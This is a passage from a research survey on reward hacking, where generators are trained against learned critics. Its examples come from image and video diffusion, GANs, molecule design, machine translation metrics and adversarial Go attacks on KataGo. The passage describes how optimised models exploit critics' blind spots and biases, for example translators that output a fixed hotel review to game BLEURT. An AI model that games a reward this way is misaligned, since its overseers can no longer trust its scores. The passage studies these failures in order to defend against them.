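The critic normally scores only the finished image, so training has to use that one score to adjust every denoising step. Liang, Zhang and Yang (2026), in *Explicit Critic Guidance for Aligning Diffusion Models*, treat denoising as a series of decisions. The state at each step consists of the current latent, the step number and the prompt, and the action is the model's prediction, which determines what noise to remove. The reward is 0 at every step except the last, where it is the critic's score. GRPO makes all the steps that led to an image with an above-average score more likely. If the critic overrates bright colours,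 those steps include the ones that made the image brighter.

### Four rewards and their artefacts

In the closest image counterpart to swapping critics, Hong, Kao and colleagues (2026) trained Janus-Pro separately on each of four rewards (*Understanding Reward Hacking in Text-to-Image Reinforcement Learning*). Janus-Pro generates an image as a sequence of tokens, much as a language model generates a sentence, rather than by diffusion, but other researchers use the same critics for diffusion models.

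| Training reward | What it scores | What the images drifted towards |
| --- | --- | --- |
| HPS | How much people would like the image | Vivid, oversaturated colours and misplaced objects |
| Grounding DINO | Whether an object detector finds what the prompt asks for | Simple scenes centred on the objects, with less variety and realism |
| ORM | Whether a fine-tuned multimodal model thinks the image matches the prompt | The same |
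| HPS + Grounding DINO | Both | Steadier, more moderate gains, but still oversaturated |

Training on each critic improved the qualities that critic measured, while others declined. Training on HPS raised the aesthetic scores and lowered the scores for matching the prompt, while training on Grounding DINO or ORM did the reverse. These blind spots changed with the critic, as others did when Wang, Du and colleagues swapped Qwen and Llama critics.

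Another part stayed put. Under all four rewards, the models produced bent tennis rackets, duplicated limbs and, in one case, a human body merged with a bear's head. To see whether critics penalise such faults, Hong and colleagues collected 202 pairs of images for the same prompts, each with one sound image and one that contained an artefact:

| Critic | Sound image scored higher | Tie | Flawed image scored higher |
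| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| HPS | 108 | 0 | 94 |
| Aesthetic Score | 84 | 0 | 118 |
| ImageReward | 133 | 7 | 62 |
| Grounding DINO | 46 | 143 | 13 |
| ORM | 39 | 149 | 14 |
| ArtifactReward (the proposed remedy) | 161 | 2 | 39 |

HPS did barely better than chance. Grounding DINO and ORM were usually right when they scored the two items in a pair differently, but each gave tied scores on more than 70% of the pairs. Under GRPO, a tie does not train the generator to avoid the artefact. Switching from HPS to ORM would therefore replace a scorer that often gets artefacts wrong with one that usually doesn't detect them.

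There is stronger evidence that none of these critics removed the artefacts than that training on them made the artefacts worse in all cases. On a benchmark where GPT-4o rates realism from 0 to 1, the 1-billion-parameter model scored 0.36 before this training, and all four rewards raised its score, to between 0.41 and 0.48. In the 7-billion-parameter model, HPS and Grounding DINO lowered realism, but ORM and the combination raised it slightly.

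For the remedy, ArtifactReward, Hong and colleagues asked an off-the-shelf vision-language model whether an image contained unrealistic artefacts, and used the probability of "no" as the score. About 200 labelled images were enough to tune the wording of the question automatically. They then added this score to each of the earlier rewards. For the larger model, GPT-4o's ratings were:

| Training reward | Realism, alone | Realism, with ArtifactReward | Aesthetics, alone | Aesthetics, with ArtifactReward |
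| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 0.55 | – | 0.55 | – |
| HPS | 0.47 | 0.66 | 0.65 | 0.58 |
| Grounding DINO | 0.52 | 0.63 | 0.54 | 0.55 |
| ORM | 0.58 | 0.64 | 0.60 | 0.58 |
| HPS + Grounding DINO | 0.57 | 0.65 | 0.68 | 0.59 |

Realism rose in every case, and aesthetics fell in three of the four. Hong and colleagues attribute the fall to less exaggerated colour. If they are right, it may not be a loss. Adding a critic for a fault that the others did not detect therefore seems to have reduced the harm. But ArtifactReward is also a learned critic, and it scored the flawed image higher in 39 of the 202 pairs. A generator trained against it for longer might learn to produce the kinds of artefact it fails to detect.

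### Adding rewards together

Liang and colleagues saw a similar pattern in diffusion models. The "critic" in their title is a value estimator, as in actor-critic methods. The rewards came from other sources, including GenEval, an automatic check that the image contains the requested objects in the requested arrangement.

When Liang and colleagues trained on GenEval alone, the models learned to draw the right objects with a simplified background or none. Adding HPS brought back richer scenes because HPS gives bare images low scores. Exploitation started later and was milder, but the shortcuts could still dominate with long enough training, so the researchers recommend stopping early. They base this on looking at images and don't measure how much milder the exploitation was. Ensembles of language critics mostly had the same effect.

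Combining the rewards also lowered the score on each one. With Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, the method scored 0.976 on GenEval when it trained on GenEval alone, and 0.924 when it trained on GenEval, HPS and a third score together. Its HPS score was 0.364 when it trained on HPS alone and 0.313 when it trained on all three.

They also tried a KL penalty and found that it mostly made runs take longer to reach a given reward. At the same reward, images from runs with the penalty showed much the same exploits as images from runs without it. This is less encouraging than the results Laidlaw and colleagues got with their χ² penalty.

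### Faults that image critics share

In *Bias at the End of the Score*, Abdel Magid, Guo and colleagues (2026) audited what widely used image critics reward. Without any training, they searched for starting noise that would make an unchanged generator produce a higher-scoring image. The search followed the gradient of the critic's score, which is the direction in which small changes to the noise raise the score fastest.

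In one experiment, the prompts mentioned an occupation but no race, such as "a photo of a doctor", and the starting noise produced a person who appeared Asian, Black or Latino. After the search, an automatic classifier judged the person's apparent race again. Averaged over the three groups, the share of images that now showed a White person was:

| Score that the search maximised | Changed to White |
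| --- | --- |
| HPS | 89% |
| ImageReward | 76% |
| CLIP | 36% |
| PickScore | 21% |
| Aesthetic Score | 20% |
| Fine detail only (control) | 20% |

The control score was not trained on data, so its 20% change comes from the search and the classifier. PickScore and Aesthetic Score were no worse than the control. HPS and ImageReward share a strong bias, even though different teams built them on different base models. Both also tended to rank White faces highest in matched sets of photographs, even when the prompt was an insult such as "dishonest".

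Replacing HPS with PickScore would largely remove the racial bias but introduce a different harm, because PickScore had the strongest tendency to sexualise the people in the images. Searching for a higher PickScore raised the share of images that a classifier flagged as sexual or otherwise unsafe by 19 percentage points for women and 7 for men.

Other biases would survive most replacements. Abdel Magid and colleagues found that the reward models they tested gave higher scores to images of men in occupations where most American workers are men, and to images of women where most are women. *Attractive Faces Skew Text-to-Image Reward Models and Leaderboards* (2026) reports that PickScore, MPS and two versions of HPS all give higher scores to attractive faces. ImageReward showed the weakest effect, which vanished when a language model wrote a caption for each image. Its effect may have been weakest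 because its annotators' instructions put the least weight on personal taste. If so, the shared bias comes from what developers ask people to judge, and a new network trained on the same kind of judgements would learn it again. However, ImageReward was among the worst models on race.

A single picture of a White doctor is an acceptable answer to "a photo of a doctor", but harm arises when nearly every picture shows a White doctor. A critic that scores one output at a time cannot detect this repetition, as with the replies that opened with "Okay". Detecting it requires comparing the generator's outputs as a whole with the range it ought to produce.

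### The adversarial game and its ideal result

Goodfellow, Pouget-Abadie and colleagues (2014), in *Generative Adversarial Nets*, proposed a critic that learns from this comparison. In a generative adversarial network (GAN), a generator turns random noise into images, and a second network, the discriminator, estimates the probability that an image came from the real data. The two networks take turns training. Unlike the critic in RLAC, the discriminator itself supplies the generator's training signal.

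Write D(x) for the discriminator's estimate for image x. The discriminator tries to maximise, and the generator to minimise,

average of log D(x) over real images + average of log(1 − D(x)) over generated images.

If the real data contain x with density p_data(x) and the generator produces it with density p_g(x), the best possible discriminator is

D*(x) = p_data(x) / (p_data(x) + p_g(x)).

An image gets a score of 1/4 if the generator produces it three times as often as it occurs in the data, and 1 if it occurs in the data but the generator never produces it. The score reflects how common that kind of image is in the data relative to the generator's output, so the generator gains by making overused images less often and neglected ones more often.

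Substituting the optimal discriminator D* into the objective gives −log 4 plus twice the Jensen–Shannon divergence between the data and the generator's output. This divergence measures the difference between two distributions and is zero only when they are identical, so the generator does best by matching the data exactly. The discriminator then outputs 1/2 everywhere and gives the generator no further correction. If the data are what people want, updating the discriminator alongside the generator removes every blind spot.

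The proof assumes that the discriminator can be any function and reaches its optimum before each update of the generator. It also assumes that training adjusts the generator's distribution directly, although in practice it adjusts a network's weights. Goodfellow and colleagues acknowledged these gaps and warned that a generator trained too long against an outdated discriminator may collapse many different noise inputs into the same image.

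### What a limited discriminator cannot detect

Three years later, Arora, Ge and colleagues (2017), in *Generalization and Equilibrium in Generative Adversarial Nets (GANs)*, asked what happens when the discriminator is a network of limited size. They measure the distance between two distributions by the largest difference that any network in the allowed class can find:

d(P, Q) = max over D in the class of | average of D under P − average of D under Q |.

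Suppose a generator has memorised m randomly chosen real images and produces nothing else. For any one discriminator, the average score over a large random sample will be close to the average over all real images. Arora and colleagues prove that a large enough sample works for every discriminator in the class at once. If the networks have p parameters, then with overwhelming probability d is at most ε as soon as m reaches roughly

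p · log(p/ε) / ε²,

leaving out constants that depend on how smooth the networks are. No discriminator of that size can then distinguish the memorised images from the full variety of real ones by more than ε. The discriminator can train on as many real images as it likes, and the result still holds, because the limit comes from its size.

Updating a discriminator selects a different network from the same class. The update can correct an error that another network in the class would not make, but no sequence of updates will reveal a fault that every network in the class misses. Fresh examples therefore help with some blind spots, but others require a larger discriminator or a different kind. This fits the simulation by Gauthier and colleagues, in which a bigger network and a full memory largely stopped the errors from moving.

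An unlimited discriminator would also fail, because training sets are finite. Arora and colleagues show that it could memorise the training images and classify everything else as fake, so even a perfect generator would look as bad as possible. According to *On the Discrimination-Generalization Tradeoff in GANs* (2017), a class of discriminators must be rich enough to detect the differences that matter, but small enough for its judgements to carry over to new images.

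The theorem shows that a generator with little variety can satisfy the discriminator, not that training will produce one. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) makes a similar point about a companion result, which shows that a mixture of a moderate number of generators can win the game. The number of images such a generator can produce may also be very large. With a million parameters and ε = 0.1, p/ε² is 100 million, and few users would notice that a generator was limited to that many images.

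Real GANs turned out to have much less variety than that. Arora and Zhang (2017), in *Do GANs actually learn the distribution?*, estimated it using the birthday paradox. Among 23 people, two probably share one of the 365 possible birthdays. In general, a sample of about √N items from N equally likely ones has a good chance of containing a repeat. *Pros and Cons of GAN Evaluation Measures* (2018) reports that in their test on celebrity faces, at least half of the batches of about 400 generated faces contained near-duplicates, which suggests about 400² = 160,000 distinct faces. The training set had just over 200,000. A version with several generators and discriminators, which Arora and colleagues had proposed, gave the same estimate.

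### A preference model that keeps learning

Recent systems combine adversarial training with current reward models. In *The Image as Its Own Reward*, Mao, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained Stable Diffusion 3 with PickScore as the reward and compared its images with reference images for the same prompts. They updated the last layers of PickScore whenever the generated images scored higher on average than the references, which they took as a sign of reward hacking. The update used the references as good examples and the generated images as bad ones.

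| Method | PickScore |
| --- | --- |
| No training | 21.70 |
| Fixed critic | 22.82 |
| Fixed critic with KL penalty | 21.84 |
| Updated critic | 22.78 |

The updated critic kept 96% of the gain in PickScore, while the KL penalty kept only an eighth. Twelve expert evaluators then compared pairs of images for 100 prompts. They preferred the image quality of the model trained with the updated critic over that of the model trained with the fixed critic 70% of the time, even though the two models had almost the same PickScore. Updating the critic evidently removed faults that PickScore does not detect.

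Updating the critic during training did less harm than keeping it fixed, but it did not remove all the blind spots. The experts found the new images more attractive than the original model's (a 72.6% win rate) but lower in quality, which in this evaluation meant more distortions and artefacts. Mao and colleagues conclude that some of PickScore's inherent bias remains.

Mao and colleagues got better results by changing the kind of critic. They used DINO, a vision model that learns general features of images without human preference labels. They kept its features fixed and trained only a small classifier on top to distinguish reference images from generated ones. The resulting generator beat the original model on aesthetics (a 72.4% win rate), quality and match to the prompt. Against the generator trained on the fixed PickScore, it won 93.5% of the comparisons on quality. These results would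 fit the explanation that PickScore's features could not represent some of the faults, so updating its last layers could not correct them. The experiment doesn't isolate that cause, because DINO also gives separate scores to small patches of the image.

Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *AdvDMD*, likewise use a continually updated discriminator as the reward to train fast generators. Their 4-step version of Stable Diffusion 3.5 scores 84.65 on a benchmark for following prompts, higher than the 40-step original. They trained it to imitate the original model at the same time, so the discriminator accounts for only part of that result.

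### A video critic that learned realness

Su, Han and colleagues (2026) show in *CORE* that updating a critic can also fail. They trained a 1.3-billion-parameter video generator on a critic that scores noisy latents directly, which avoids decoding each video. A fixed critic of this kind is easy to exploit. Without other safeguards, the videos began to blur after 15 training steps and had collapsed by step 100. Adding ordinary training on real videos slowed the decline but did not stop it, and by step 500 the critic scored generated videos well above real ones (0.75 against 0.55).

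They then updated the critic on the generator's latest videos. The benchmark scores below run from 0 to 100:

| Training | Step | Amount of motion | Consistency of the subject | Image quality |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | – | 68.1 | 96.4 | 67.9 |
| Fixed critic, with training on real videos | 1,000 | 27.8 | 97.6 | 64.2 |
| Updated critic, simple version | 300 | 89.7 | 95.6 | 63.8 |
| Updated critic, simple version | 750 | 19.4 | 97.5 | 62.1 |
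| CORE | 600 | 86.7 | 92.9 | 64.4 |

In the simple version, motion increased at first and then almost vanished. The consistency score rose only because a subject that hardly moves is easy to keep consistent, so the changing critic ended up with the same exploit as the fixed one.

Su and colleagues point to a weakness in the usual adversarial set-up. A critic that learns only to separate real videos from generated ones learns realness, not quality. It may rely on traces of the generation process that no viewer would notice, and it has no reason to prefer a lively real video to a dull one. They therefore added real videos that people had labelled as poor, for instance because nothing moves in them. With C for the critic's score, the loss for each prompt is

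−log σ( C(good real) − C(generated) ) − 0.5 · log σ( C(good real) − C(poor real) ).

This is the Bradley-Terry loss for two comparisons. The first part trains the critic to recognise generated videos, and the second trains it to rank one real video above another.

However, the poor videos were not enough by themselves to prevent collapse. According to Su and colleagues, the simple version and CORE differ only in how the generator uses the score, so the runs that collapsed apparently had the poor videos too. In the simple version, the generator is trained towards a score of 0.9, but the critic scores both real and generated videos at about 0.55, so it always pushes the generator to score higher. In CORE, the generator only has to match the score of a good real video for the same prompt. On 44% of training steps it had already done so, and the critic did not push it further. Another term pulls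 the features of the generated video towards those of the real one.

Part of CORE's protection therefore comes from optimising less. CORE raised the generator's overall benchmark score from 83.96 to 84.92. A longer run would be a stronger test, because the reported results stop at step 600 and the simple version still had plenty of motion at step 400 before it collapsed.

### Matching the data or meeting people's wishes

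Even a perfect discriminator would only train the generator to match the reference data. Suppose that 10% of the reference images show malformed hands. A generator that matches the data will draw malformed hands 10% of the time, and the ideal discriminator D* will score all its images 0.5. If the generator learns to draw every hand correctly, D* will score its images 0.9 / (0.9 + 1) = 0.47 but would score an image with malformed hands 1. Training on those scores would push the generator to draw malformed hands again.

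Mao and colleagues used reference images from another generator, Qwen-Image, so the critic learned to reward whatever was typical of that model, including any faults. When they used anime pictures as references instead, the same method trained the generator to produce anime, which shows that the critic scores images by their resemblance to the references.

CORE's results include a small example of this. For videos with little motion, image quality fell from 70.4 to 66.2, which Su and colleagues say is consistent with the generator moving towards the look of its low-resolution training videos. The term that pulls generated features towards real ones also led the generator to copy the reference video's camera movement and motion, whether or not the prompt specified them. The labels on the poor videos are the critic's only information about which real videos people consider better, and they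 cover only the faults that somebody chose to label.

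## Molecule design, machine translation and Go

Most people can't tell whether a molecule would block a protein or whether a Finnish translation is accurate. Researchers in those two fields often check one learned evaluator against another, and the results are harder to interpret than they look. Go has a better check because the rules decide who has won.

### Control predictors for molecules

In drug design, a generator proposes molecules that might act on a chosen protein. Testing every candidate in a laboratory would take too long, so a learned predictor often scores them instead. Renz, Van Rompaey and colleagues (2019), in *On Failure Modes of Molecule Generators and Optimizers*, examined how generators affect such scores. For each of three proteins, they randomly split the known molecules in half and trained three random forests. A random forest is a set of decision trees built with some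 randomness, and its score here is the share of trees that classify a molecule as active.

| Predictor | Training data | Role |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Optimisation predictor | Half 1 | Supplies the score that the generator maximises |
| Model control | Half 1, with a different random seed | Only scores the results |
| Data control | Half 2 | Only scores the results |

Write O, M and D for the three scores. The gap between the optimisation predictor and the data control then splits into two parts:

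O − D = (O − M) + (M − D).

O and M come from forests trained on the same data, so a gap between them reflects the quirks of one forest. M and D come from forests trained on different molecules, so on average a gap between them reflects the quirks of the half of the data used to train the generator's predictor. If a group of molecules averages 0.9 on O, 0.7 on M and 0.4 on D, the forest accounts for 0.2 of the gap between O and D, and the data for 0.3. Neither part includes errors that forests would learn from both halves of the data.

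Renz and colleagues ran three kinds of generator ten times each on every protein. The optimisation score always rose further than the control scores, and the data control score sometimes stopped rising or fell. *An Empirical Critique of Molecular Generation Evaluation*, a summary of their paper, reports that the data accounted for more of the gap between the optimisation and control scores than the forest did. Many of the high-scoring molecules contained parts that a chemist would reject, such as reactive groups or chains that nobody could synthesise.

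The generators never trained on the controls, so the experiment did not replace a critic in the full sense. But the data were split at random and the forests are of the same kind, so a generator that maximised D should find molecules that D scores much higher than O does, and swapping the predictors would move the errors. Renz and colleagues recommend stopping the generator when the control scores stop rising, which requires setting aside part of the data for a control.

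### Predictors that already disagreed

Langevin, Vuilleumier and Bianciotto (2022) pointed out in *Explaining and avoiding failure modes in goal-directed generation of small molecules* that this argument rests on the untested assumption that the three forests agree about ordinary molecules with high scores. Each dataset held only 667 to 842 molecules, 40 to 140 of them active, so the forests had little data to learn from.

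To test the assumption, Langevin and colleagues held back a tenth of the molecules before training the forests, then added close structural variants of these molecules to smooth the estimates. Among the held-out molecules with the highest optimisation scores, the optimisation and data control scores already differed by about 0.3 on average. For EGFR, a target of cancer drugs, the top molecules had an optimisation score between 0.5 and 0.6 and a data control score below 0.2. No generator was involved, so picking the molecules that one noisy predictor scores highest is enough to create a gap.

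They next estimated the control scores to expect during generation. For each optimisation score the generated molecules reached, they took held-out molecules with a similar optimisation score and built a range that should contain 95% of their control scores. The control scores of the generated molecules never fell below this range. The test is lenient because it compares averages over a run with a range for individual molecules, and an average can change a lot without leaving that range. Langevin and colleagues say that the initial disagreement could explain the whole gap, but that the generators may still exploit errors.

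They also built two cases in which the predictors agreed from the start. For one protein, they paired similar molecules and split each pair between the two halves. For another, they doubled the number of trees and required at least three molecules in each final branch, which makes a forest less sensitive to single examples. They started the generators from held-out molecules instead of a random sample from a large database. The gap almost disappeared in both cases.

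The pairing makes the result for the first protein less convincing. When the two halves contain many near-identical molecules, their predictors will learn many of the same errors, so the data control is a weaker check than before. The second case doesn't have this problem, but even there, some of the generated molecules were useless to a chemist. They had long chains with sulphur–sulphur bonds and repeated nitrogen-rich rings of the same type. The predictors agreed about these molecules because they all predicted activity and none predicted stability.

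A gap between two critics therefore has to be compared with a baseline before anyone can call it exploitation. Suppose a generated molecule scores 0.55 with the optimisation predictor and 0.15 with the data control. If ordinary molecules that score 0.55 average 0.18 on the control, then 0.37 of the 0.40 gap is also present in ordinary molecules. The gap can also widen during training without exploitation. In the held-out data, the gap to the data control grew with the optimisation score, so a generator that merely moved towards high-scoring ordinary molecules would widen it too. The same caution applies to the growing disagreement that Coste and colleagues saw among their language critics.

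The baseline matters more for explaining the failure than for judging its harm. If a drug company synthesises the top-scoring molecules, they will be worse than predicted whether the generator was steered towards the predictor's errors or simply picking the highest scores favoured molecules the predictor had overrated. But if selection is the cause, a better predictor should help more than a more conservative generator.

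*Controllable Molecular Generative Foundation Models* (2026) still uses control predictors. It re-scored finished molecules with other types of predictor and found that the ranking of the competing generators held up. But all the predictors had trained on the same data, so this is a model control without a data control. A ranking can also stay the same when every generator exploits the predictors equally.

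Other researchers restrict the generator. In *A data-driven generative strategy to avoid reward hacking in multi-objective molecular design*, Yoshizawa, Ishida and colleagues (2025) used three predictors, for activity against EGFR, metabolic stability and the ability to cross membranes. A molecule earned a reward only if it was similar enough to some molecule in each predictor's training data. An automatic search set the required similarity, on a scale from 0 to 1, at 0.66, 0.55 and 0.43. Without the restriction, the designs had high predicted scores but looked nothing like known EGFR drugs. With it, they shared a structure typical of such drugs, and one was a drug that regulators had already approved. Like the χ² penalty of Laidlaw and colleagues, the restriction left the predictors' blind spots in place but kept the generator out of them. It also prevents the method from finding a good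 molecule unlike any in the data.

### Translators trained on a quality metric

Translation researchers score their systems with automatic metrics, most of which compare a translation with a reference written by a person. BLEU, the oldest in common use, counts matching words and phrases. BLEURT and COMET are neural networks fitted to people's ratings, much like preference reward models. Such metrics can be used in place of reward models. In *Reward Models are Metrics in a Trench Coat* (2025), a three-year-old translation metric with 550 million parameters did about as well as two leading reward models at picking the better of two German translations, and better than both on Chinese.

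Yan, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *BLEURT Has Universal Translations*, trained translation models in six directions, between English and German, Chinese or Finnish. They then trained each model further on one metric at a time. The model proposed 12 translations of a sentence, and training made those with higher metric scores more likely. When the training metric peaked, the scores for English to German had changed as follows:

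| Metric used for training | Its own score | BLEU | COMET | UniTE |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| BERTScore | +0.7% | +0.7% | +4.6% | +4.3% |
| BARTScore | +92% | −100% | −574% | −397% |
| BLEURT | +15% | −100% | −435% | −423% |
| COMET | +13% | −15% | +13% | +11% |
| UniTE | +19% | −32% | +3% | +19% |

A fall of more than 100% means the score turned negative. The model trained on BLEURT had stopped translating, and for more than a third of the 3,003 test sentences it produced one of two nearly identical German passages praising a hotel's location and staff. BLEURT scored such a passage 0.87 against the reference "123" and 0.90 against "a". A German-to-English model trained on BARTScore repeated "Mallorca!" over and over.

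Yan and colleagues found many hotel reviews in the translation data, which probably made such sentences easy for the model to produce. They suspect that BLEURT doesn't penalize these sentences because its training data came from the same sources. This fits Lyu and colleagues' findings on which exploits spread. BARTScore instead measures how probable a text is under a language model, and simple repetition is very probable.

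Training on BARTScore lowered scores on the other metrics in all six translation directions, but training on BLEURT did so only for translations out of English. Training on COMET or UniTE never caused a collapse, but it lowered BLEU in every direction, which could mean freer wording or worse translation. Training on either one also tended to raise the other's score, but both use the same pretrained model, so their agreement is weak evidence of quality. Yan and colleagues warn that a defect common to all the metrics would not show up in such an experiment.

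Yan and colleagues got rid of the hotel passage by training on BLEURT together with either BERTScore or COMET. They measured the variety of the output by its entropy, which is log₂ 3003 = 11.55 bits when all 3,003 sentences are different. With BLEURT alone it was 6.58 bits, as if the model chose evenly among about 96 sentences. With either combination it was 11.55 bits, so the model had practically stopped repeating itself. Training on BLEURT and COMET together also raised the COMET and UniTE scores by about 14.5%.

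This result is better than most ensembles of language critics achieved because BLEURT and COMET did not share that blind spot. In the table, the passage that BLEURT scored highest got a very low score from COMET. However, the evidence that translation improved comes from other metrics, one of which was part of the training reward.

### Tuned to one metric, judged by others

Pombal, Guerreiro and colleagues (2025), in *Adding Chocolate to Mint*, looked at what happens when developers use one metric to choose translations and a related one to evaluate them. A translation model produced 20 candidates for each English sentence, and a metric picked the Chinese translation to keep. No training was involved, so the pressure on the metric was mild:

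| Translation chosen by | COMET | BLEURT | BLEU | chrF |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The model's default | 87.22 | 72.89 | 44.46 | 43.23 |
| COMET | 88.38 | 72.55 | 40.21 | 39.75 |
| BLEURT | 87.06 | 74.33 | 39.14 | 38.91 |

Translations tended to score higher on the metric used to choose them. A lead of more than one COMET point normally means that people would prefer the higher-scoring system over 90% of the time, but BLEU and chrF, which count matching words and characters, both fell by several points.

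Pombal and colleagues also had a baseline of the kind that Langevin and colleagues call for. They compared a large translation model with a small one, neither of which had used a metric to choose its output. COMET and chrF agreed on which translation was better for more than 70% of sentences. When the researchers used COMET to choose the translations, agreement fell to about 63%. Most of the disagreement therefore existed already, and a minority of sentences accounted for the distortion. Selecting with COMET still caused a shift, and sentences whose chrF score did not change now typically had a higher COMET score.

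Compared with human ratings from a public translation contest, COMET also overrated translations chosen by COMET. Choosing translations with BLEURT inflated their COMET scores too, though less. The two metrics' scores for individual translations have a correlation of 0.75, so either metric is a poor check on the other. When Pombal and colleagues used metrics only to select training data, the distortion was weaker, and scores on nearly all metrics, including BLEU, were better than with randomly selected data.

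Full reinforcement learning optimizes a metric more strongly. Liu, Ouyang and colleagues (2026), in *Mending the Holes*, trained translation models on MetricX, which can score a translation without a reference, from −25 (worst) to 0 (best). It gave −2.36 to a Korean translation that should have been in Chinese, and −3.08 to an English paraphrase of the English original. In some languages, models trained on it learned to repeat the source sentence.

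Liu and colleagues repaired the reward in steps. They first added a score for how well the words of the translation match those of the source, which penalises additions and omissions. Like MetricX, this score ignores which language the words are in, so a policy could still translate into the wrong language. They therefore added a program that identifies the language. But the matching score also favours words copied from the source, and policies began to mix languages, which the program often missed. Liu and colleagues dealt with this by adding a tool that detects mixed-language text.

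Each repair left something to exploit, but not all of it was new. MetricX had tolerated the wrong language from the start, and that flaw survived the first repair, while the matching score added an incentive to mix languages. Even so, with all the checks in place, the trained model beat LLaMAX, the strong multilingual model from which training had started, by a large margin across 1,414 translation directions. The evaluation used reference translations and included BLEU scores and a Gemini judge as well as MetricX, so the result doesn't depend on the metric that supplied the reward.

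### Hardened Go programs

Unlike a second metric, the result of a Go game cannot share the errors of the model it is used to check. KataGo, a leading open-source Go program, combines a neural network that suggests moves and estimates the chance of winning with a search through possible continuations. The number of "visits" per move measures how much it searches. In 2023 researchers trained an opponent that beat KataGo in 97% of games, although amateurs could easily beat that opponent. The opponent used a cyclic attack, in which KataGo builds a ring of stones around a small enemy group, fails to detect that the ring is in danger, and loses it.

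Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested three defences. KataGo's developers had already begun to start a small share of its practice games from cyclic positions. Tseng and colleagues themselves ran nine rounds in which the program trained against the latest opponent and a new opponent then trained against the program. They also built a new program with a vision transformer, a different kind of network, to see whether the old architecture was at fault. They then trained opponents against each defended program:

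| Program | Visits per move | Type of attack | Opponent's win rate | Opponent's training cost, as a share of the program's |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Original KataGo | 4,096 | Cyclic | 97% | 10% |
| Trained on cyclic positions, December 2023 | 512 | Gift | 91% | 6% |
| The same | 4,096 | Cyclic | 65% | 13% |
| Trained on cyclic positions, May 2024 | 4,096 | Cyclic | 75% | 9% |
| The same | 65,536 | Cyclic | 56% | 9% |
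| After nine rounds, against the final opponent | 65,536 | Cyclic | 42% | 26% |
| After nine rounds, against a fresh opponent | 512 | Cyclic | 81% | 5% |
| Vision transformer | 65,536 | Cyclic | 78% | 467% |

The compute figures include the training of the earlier opponents that most of these attackers started from, so adapting an existing attack took much less compute than the last column suggests. The attack on the May 2024 program needed about 290 GPU-days of new training, while the program itself took about 41,500 to train. The vision transformer appears to take a lot of compute to beat, relative to its own training, only because Tseng and colleagues had trained it briefly, for 563 GPU-days. Adapting the old opponent to it took about 410 GPU-days.

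The defences had some success. The nine-round program lost only a few per cent of games against the attacks it had trained on, and the fresh opponent's win rate fell from 81% to 4% when the program's search increased from 512 visits to 4,096. But the nine-round program had become weaker at ordinary Go, losing 66% of its games against the version of KataGo it started from.

Nearly all the new attacks were variations on the old one, with a larger ring, for example, or a smaller group inside it. Even the fresh opponent found a cyclic attack, though it had started from a version that didn't use one and had never played the intermediate programs. A person who knows the trick can defend against every variant by capturing the inner group first. The programs learned to defend against each variant separately, like the robot that stops breaking white vases but still breaks a blue one. The exception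 was the gift attack, in which KataGo gives away two stones and a rule against repeating positions then stops it from recapturing.

Changing the architecture did not help much either. The original opponent, with no further training, still won 2.5% of its games against the vision transformer at 512 visits. Tseng and colleagues suspect the cause is self-play training, which all these programs share. They also cite another group's hybrid of the two architectures, which was more robust on cyclic positions but still vulnerable.

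Every opponent can play every program, so Tseng and colleagues could make the comparison that was missing from the retraining experiments by Wolf and colleagues and by Baldo and colleagues. Later programs usually beat earlier opponents, provided the programs searched at least 16 positions per move. Later opponents also beat earlier programs, so the weaknesses they exploited were present before the hardening, which stopped some variants of the cyclic attack but not others. Over these nine rounds, the blind spots shrank a little and mostly persisted rather than moving. Only the gift attack might exploit a new weakness, and that weakness may have been there all along.

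### From a player to a critic

An opponent learns to reach positions that KataGo's network misjudges, much as a policy learns to write outputs that a critic misjudges. Hardening KataGo resembles retraining a critic on the exploits found so far. The comparison is limited because KataGo was a player in these experiments, not a reward model, and its opponents earned their reward by winning real games rather than by hacking a proxy.

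A critic is harder to defend than KataGo in several ways. A policy writes the whole output itself, whereas a Go opponent has to steer the game into a bad position while KataGo plays against it. KataGo can also search further when a position is difficult, and the rules of Go automatically determine the correct result of every practice game. Retraining a preference model takes new human judgements or another model's labels, which may be wrong.

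But the Go opponents trained only to beat one frozen program, and their developers kept training them until they won or stopped improving. A developer who trains a chatbot can stop early, penalise drift from the original model or start again with a fresh policy. The Go results are therefore better evidence about determined attackers than about how much harm ordinary training does.

The amounts of computation needed for attack and defence may carry over better. Tseng and colleagues found that defending against any fixed attack took little computation. In their nine rounds, finding new attacks took 18 times as much computation as training the program to resist them. They think that a large enough collection of attacks might make a Go program fully robust, and that the way to build that collection is to speed up the search for attacks.

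## What it shows when no exploit is found

Tseng and colleagues kept training opponents against their hardened Go programs until some opponents won, so they knew that weaknesses remained. But reviewers testing a new critic often read a sample of outputs, find no bad one with a high score, and have to decide how strongly that suggests the critic has no weaknesses.

### Three thousand clean outputs

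Suppose reviewers check 3,000 randomly chosen outputs and none of them is an exploit. If exploits made up a share p of all outputs, the chance of seeing none would be

(1 − p)^3000.

This chance falls to 5% when p is about 0.1%, so the reviewers can be 95% confident that the rate is no higher than that.

Training draws far more outputs than reviewers can read. Baldo and colleagues trained their policies for 200 steps with 512 responses each, or 102,400 responses. An exploit that occurs in 0.1% of responses would appear about 100 times, and training could reinforce it each time. If it scored two points above the other 15 responses in its group, GRPO would give it an advantage of nearly 1.9 and each of the others a disadvantage of about 0.1. To be 95% confident that an exploit has less than a 5% chance of appearing during the run, reviewers would have to read about six million outputs without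 finding one. They would also have to recognise every exploit they read. If they noticed only half, the upper limit they could place on the exploit's rate would double.

The calculation also assumes that the output distribution stays fixed, but training changes it. An exploit that appears in 0.1% of outputs before training, and that the critic scores seven points above everything else, would make up 52% of outputs under the KL-penalised optimum with β = 1.

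Rarity does offer some protection. In a simplified model of training, Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026), in *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, compared a policy trained on a flawed critic with one trained on the true reward. If the critic errs only on a certain set of outputs, the two policies' probabilities for any kind of output differ by at most ε throughout a run of length T, provided that the set's starting probability is no more than

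2ε / (Δ · e^(10B²T)).

Here Δ is the critic's largest error and B depends on how the model represents outputs. Because T is in the exponent, each fixed increase in training divides the permitted probability by the same factor. A clean sample is therefore much better evidence about a short run than about a long one.

### What reward-model benchmarks predict

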